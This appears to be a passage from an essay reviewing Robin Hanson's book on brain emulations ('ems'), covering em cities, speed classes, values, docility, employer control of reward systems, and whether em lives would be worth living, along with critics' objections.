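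In a note added to the post, Hanson concedes that workers copied from the same highly trained em would find it easier to share values and could coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. He also grants that coordination can bring huge gains in war, though he says it is unclear how far those gains depend on shared values. If a loyal clan could accept losing nine members in ten, its neighbors would have to prepare for that even if contracts worked better everywhere else.

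## Where would ems live, and what would fill their days?

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few huge, dense cities, or perhaps just one. Human cities stop growing partly because traffic gets worse as they get bigger. Ems would mostly meet in virtual reality, so a thousand of them could gather in one room without moving any hardware. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Hanson argues that this could lead to much larger cities. Nations might then merge with cities, leaving only a few that mattered.

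### Fifteen kilometers

Hanson argues that ems would need cities even though they can meet online, because signals take time to travel. He says ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality when delays are shorter than their reaction times, and he puts the maximum distance for kilo-ems at 15 kilometers.

Hanson's figure can be reconstructed from human reaction time. If a human takes 0.1 seconds to react, a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, takes 0.1 milliseconds, and light covers 30 kilometers in that time. A remark and its reply make a round trip, so the two ems can be at most 15 kilometers apart. In general, the limit is 15,000 kilometers divided by the em's speed relative to a human's. Ems at human speed could chat with almost anyone on Earth, while ems at a million times human speed would have to be within 15 meters of each other. Signals in glass fiber travel about a third slower,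 which would reduce the kilo-em's limit to 10 kilometers.

A kilo-em in New York who said hello to one in Los Angeles would wait about 26 subjective seconds for an answer. Alexander imagines an airliner that flies that route in an hour, which a kilo-em would experience as about 42 days. The em could avoid the wait by pausing or by sending its file over a communication line, but goods have to travel physically. A van crossing 15 kilometers of city at 60 kilometers an hour would take more than ten subjective days. Hanson therefore expects ems to make most things locally and to have little interest in space travel.

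Caplan doubts that ems would cluster. He says telecommuting hasn't changed human cities much, and virtual beings would lose most of the social reasons to live near others. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual meetings would be a nearly perfect substitute for real ones, but only at close distances. Perhaps 20 percent of ems would also do physical tasks, and all ems would run on hardware that needs maintenance.

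Baum (2017), in his *Futures* review *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, finds some of Hanson's evidence strained. For example, Hanson cites a news article about the size of Amazon's data centers to support his claim that ems would still gain from living in cities. Hanson replies in *Baum on Age of Em* that economists understand fairly well what pushes activity together and apart. He argues that ems would face less travel congestion, one of the main forces against big cities, while most of the forces in favor would remain.

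That is a good argument for clustering, but the 15 kilometers are better understood as the size of a district in which kilo-ems can talk easily than as the edge of the city. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson himself says that the distance people can commute in an hour has shaped cities more than communication delays have. The argument from delay also depends on ems running fast, because if most ran at human speed, they would have little reason to live close together on that account.

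### Ice in, near-boiling water out

Hardware packed this tightly would produce a lot of heat. Hanson thinks branching cooling pipes, each smaller than the one it splits from, would fill about half the volume of an em city. They might carry in a slurry of ice and water and carry out water close to boiling, in which case the hardware would be about that hot too.

The slurry helps because melting ice absorbs a lot of heat. A kilogram that starts as half ice and leaves at nearly 100°C removes about 585 kilojoules, roughly 14 times as much as a kilogram of water that warms by ten degrees. The city can therefore remove the same heat with much less water.

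More efficient computers wouldn't remove the problem. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expects that around 2035 computers will use about as little energy per operation as physics allows for erasing a bit of information. After that, engineers could save energy by erasing fewer bits, which means running each part more slowly. If a part runs at speed s, the energy cost per operation is proportional to s and the hardware rent to 1/s, so the total is lowest when the two are equal. This fits Hanson's prediction that ems would spend about as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. An em that wanted to think faster would rent more slow parts instead of speeding up the ones it had.

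The *Infrastructure* chapter of The Age of Em describes cities that are sealed, and perhaps domed, to control dust, humidity and vibration. The heat, pressure and chemicals inside might be dangerous to humans, who would have to stay out of most of the city. High rents would lead builders to extend the city center farther above and below ground. They would put the densest hardware in the center and the lightest devices on the upper floors.

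Hanson expects buildings made of prefabricated modules that brace one another against the wind. These buildings wouldn't last as long as ours or resist earthquakes as well. That seems sensible if the era lasts two years, since a site with a damaging earthquake every 200 years would have about a 1 percent chance of one in that time. Ems with physical jobs would use bodies small enough to keep up with their minds. A kilo-em's body would be about a millimeter tall.

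### Speed and rank

Ems running at different speeds would find it hard to talk to each other. If one runs eight times as fast as another, it experiences an eight-minute wait for an answer that takes the slower em one minute to give. Hanson expects speeds to settle into clumps about a factor of eight apart, so the groups closest in speed to kilo-ems, which run at 1,000 times human speed, might run at 125 and 8,000 times human speed. Cities might have separate districts for each speed.

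Faster ems would mostly live near the city center, along with ems whose jobs need a lot of contact with others. But the very fastest would often live at the edges. A team running at a million times human speed can talk easily only to ems within 15 meters, so it would gain little from a central location.

Hanson thinks fast ems would have higher status. They would tend to be the bosses, host the meetings and hear news first. Slow speeds would remind ems of humans and retirees, who can no longer compete for work, and of death, since a very slow em would experience little of the era. Clumps of ems running at similar speeds would therefore become social classes, and speeding up for an afternoon wouldn't change an em's class. A few slow ems might still earn respect for thinking long term and be good people to trust with investments.

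An em that moved up one speed clump would need eight times as much hardware and would spend its savings eight times as fast in calendar time.

### A beautiful office and a long day

An em city would look harsh and functional, but most ems would rarely see it directly. Hanson expects them to spend their leisure in virtual places of spectacular comfort and beauty, where the software prevents violence, and to work in virtual offices that are pleasant but not too distracting. Most background characters would be simple software, because a virtual waiter who could really think would cost about as much to run as the customer.

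Hanson suggests that ems might work 12 hours of each subjective day. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, or roughly six 12-hour days. Ems would usually run faster during leisure than at work. An em running at eight times its working speed could fit a two-hour evening into 15 minutes of office time at no extra cost.

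Most ems would be at least 50 years old in subjective time, because employers would copy workers at their most productive age. That age depends on the job. According to figures Alexander quotes from the book, painters who work by trial and error peak at 46 to 52, while painters who start from a clear idea peak at 24 to 34. As people age, they tend to become calmer, more trusting and less likely to commit crimes, so Hanson expects ems to prefer peace to excitement.

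Hanson thinks ems would agree to spend occasional days in simulations that they couldn't tell from ordinary life. An em left alone with its firm's money would therefore suspect a test and behave honestly.

### Farmer values

Hanson expects ems to care more about work, honor, order, hierarchy and religion than people in rich countries do now, and less about leisure, travel, variety and consensus. He calls the first group farmer values and the second forager values. Attitudes to sex would be an exception and stay closer to those of foragers.

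Hanson's argument rests partly on ems' poverty. In the interview with Fitch, he says farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make people live in ways that didn't come naturally to foragers. The threats behind that pressure work less well on people with money to fall back on, so as industry made us richer, we drifted back toward forager attitudes. Ems on near-subsistence wages would be easier to threaten, as farmers were.

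Caplan objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, since richer people tend to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replies that he was relying on differences between rich and poor nations. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Hanson quotes in *Age of Em Criticism*, asks how anyone knows what foragers valued, when so few of their societies survived into recorded history. Hanson says he would rather trust the anthropologists. But the part of the argument about threats doesn't depend on foragers. An em that lost its job would soon be unable to pay for its hardware, so it would have good reason to follow its employer's customs.

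Hanson also expects ems to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and good at getting up early, because he thinks such people are more productive and employers would select for productivity. Employers would choose so few people that even a weak correlation would matter. If religiosity and productivity both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.1, the most productive one in eight million people would average about half a standard deviation above the mean in religiosity. The typical em would then be more religious than about 70 percent of humans, though many ems would still be unbelievers. This assumes that the pattern among ordinary workers also holds among extraordinary ones, which it may not.

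### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Caplan agrees that selection would be severe but expects a different result. In his review on Econlib, he asks why employers wouldn't copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. He thinks that if they did, much of what Hanson says about em society would be wrong. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he calls talk of ems' love lives and religiosity "silly".

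Caplan also thinks most people wouldn't regard ems as human. In another post on Econlib (2016), he predicts that we would treat them much as we treat characters in a video game, which would leave self-interested employers free to enslave them. Copying would make this easier. On Bet On It, he describes how an employer could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and use the results to set targets for all the others.

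Hanson replies that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and he challenges Caplan to name any who are. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reviews research on slavery and personality and finds that docility is most strongly associated with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive, but also with agreeableness, which makes them more productive. Owners controlled slaves most closely, and used pain most, in simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs usually had more freedom and could sometimes keep part of what they earned. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) complains that the review was too quick and that some of its statements are "simply wrong".

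Low wages also make slavery less profitable. If a free em earns 10 percent more than it costs to run, an owner can take at most that 10 percent and must pay for any guards out of it.

Caplan replies, again on Econlib, that research on motivation is based on workers who are free to quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't free to quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. This is a reasonable argument that fear could drive skilled work, but it does little to show that ems would lack personalities, since those scientists still had marriages, rivalries and opinions.

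The bell-curve model suggests that for the typical em to be as docile as the most docile one in a thousand humans, the correlation between docility and value to an employer would have to be about 0.6. Personality traits seldom predict job performance nearly that well. Employers who owned their workers might value docility more than firms do now, so Caplan could still be right in a world that allowed slavery.

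Caplan and Hanson also tested how much of the book depends on this dispute. Caplan checked five random pages and judged Hanson 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 claims, or 63 percent, and said half of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be robot-like. Those six were mostly about identity, clans and personality. The other six included Caplan's doubts about cities, which don't depend on how docile ems are.

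### Drugs, rewards and wandering minds

Alexander is more worried about what employers would do to ems after choosing them. Hanson rules out redesigning minds but still allows small tweaks that work like drugs. An employer could give an em the equivalent of a strong stimulant, aimed only at the parts of the brain that need it, without worrying about side effects on a body. Antidepressants can already suppress sexual desire. An employer might also control the em's reward center, which makes experiences feel good.

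A worker who started to daydream about philosophy would get a higher dose. Alexander expects this to end with workers who never think about anything but their task, and never want to. He sees almost no interesting difference between such a world and an economy of machines that trade with one another after the humans have gone.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that much of what Alexander fears losing is useful. Breaks seem to raise output even among workers who are already motivated. A wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Workers who only do their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people do that. Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays, so Hanson thinks employers would want many copies of him much as he is. Hanson also says that we already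 admire workaholics, and he doesn't see why we wouldn't value ems who resemble them.

A commenter under the post pointed out that finding better tweaks would be very profitable. An em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing power could take over a whole industry. With margins as thin as Hanson expects, unmodified ems would struggle to keep up.

Hanson's evidence also comes from humans, who get tired and have to live with their colleagues for years. A spur made for an hour of accounting needs no break and would gain little from a love affair. Since Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, his reply gives more reason to expect leisure among the ems who make spurs than in the average hour of em life.

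Hanson says he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive early in the era, but he offers no long-term assurances. His view of the early era is plausible, but Alexander's fear becomes harder to dismiss as the era goes on, because it would last for subjective millennia and researchers could test each new tweak on thousands of copies.

### Are these lives worth living?

Hanson thinks the em world does well if we count how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people tend to be happier. If the correlation between productivity and happiness were 0.2, the same bell-curve model would make the typical em happier than about 85 percent of humans. But productive people today also get money, admiration and a choice of jobs, which probably explains some of their happiness. Most ems would be poor, and no more talented than the ems around them. Hanson answers that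 being poor hurts less when nearly everyone else is poor too.

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, but thinks that if they were, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish". If there were a trillion ems, even a small share of bad lives would matter a great deal, because one percent would be ten billion, more than the number of humans alive today.

Baum finds the case for creating this world unpersuasive, mainly because he expects ems to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. He notes that Hanson proposes subsidies to bring it about sooner. Hanson replies that he tried not to take much of a position on the world's overall value.

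Alexander accepts that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds if ems really are happy to work all day. He still thinks we might defend our own values, however provincial, and points out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment. Hanson asks readers to look at the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it.

I see no good reason to discount ems' contentment just because they are content only as a result of employers selecting them for it. Somebody who loves her work hasn't been fooled just because her employer hired her for that reason, and her enjoyment is worth as much as anyone else's. But if an employer controls an em's reward center, she might be content whatever happened to her, so nobody could tell from her contentment whether she was being treated well.

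Selection causes a milder form of this problem. Employers would choose ems who work hard and don't complain, and some of those ems might be unhappy. A clan that hid its misery could get as many jobs as a cheerful one, so an em's claim to be happy would be weak evidence that it was, though actual happiness would still count in favor of its world.

Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, which would give the most miserable a way out. Those who didn't use it might still be unhappy, because people can cling to lives they don't enjoy. He says much less about other rights. He notes that many legal systems could govern who may create an em, but for most of the book he assumes only that people usually create ems to fill jobs. In *FT Reviews Age of Em*, he quotes Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times, who says he is most tentative and brief on some of the most profound questions, which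 leaves "a hole". One question that still needs an answer is whether an employer may adjust an em's rewards without its consent.
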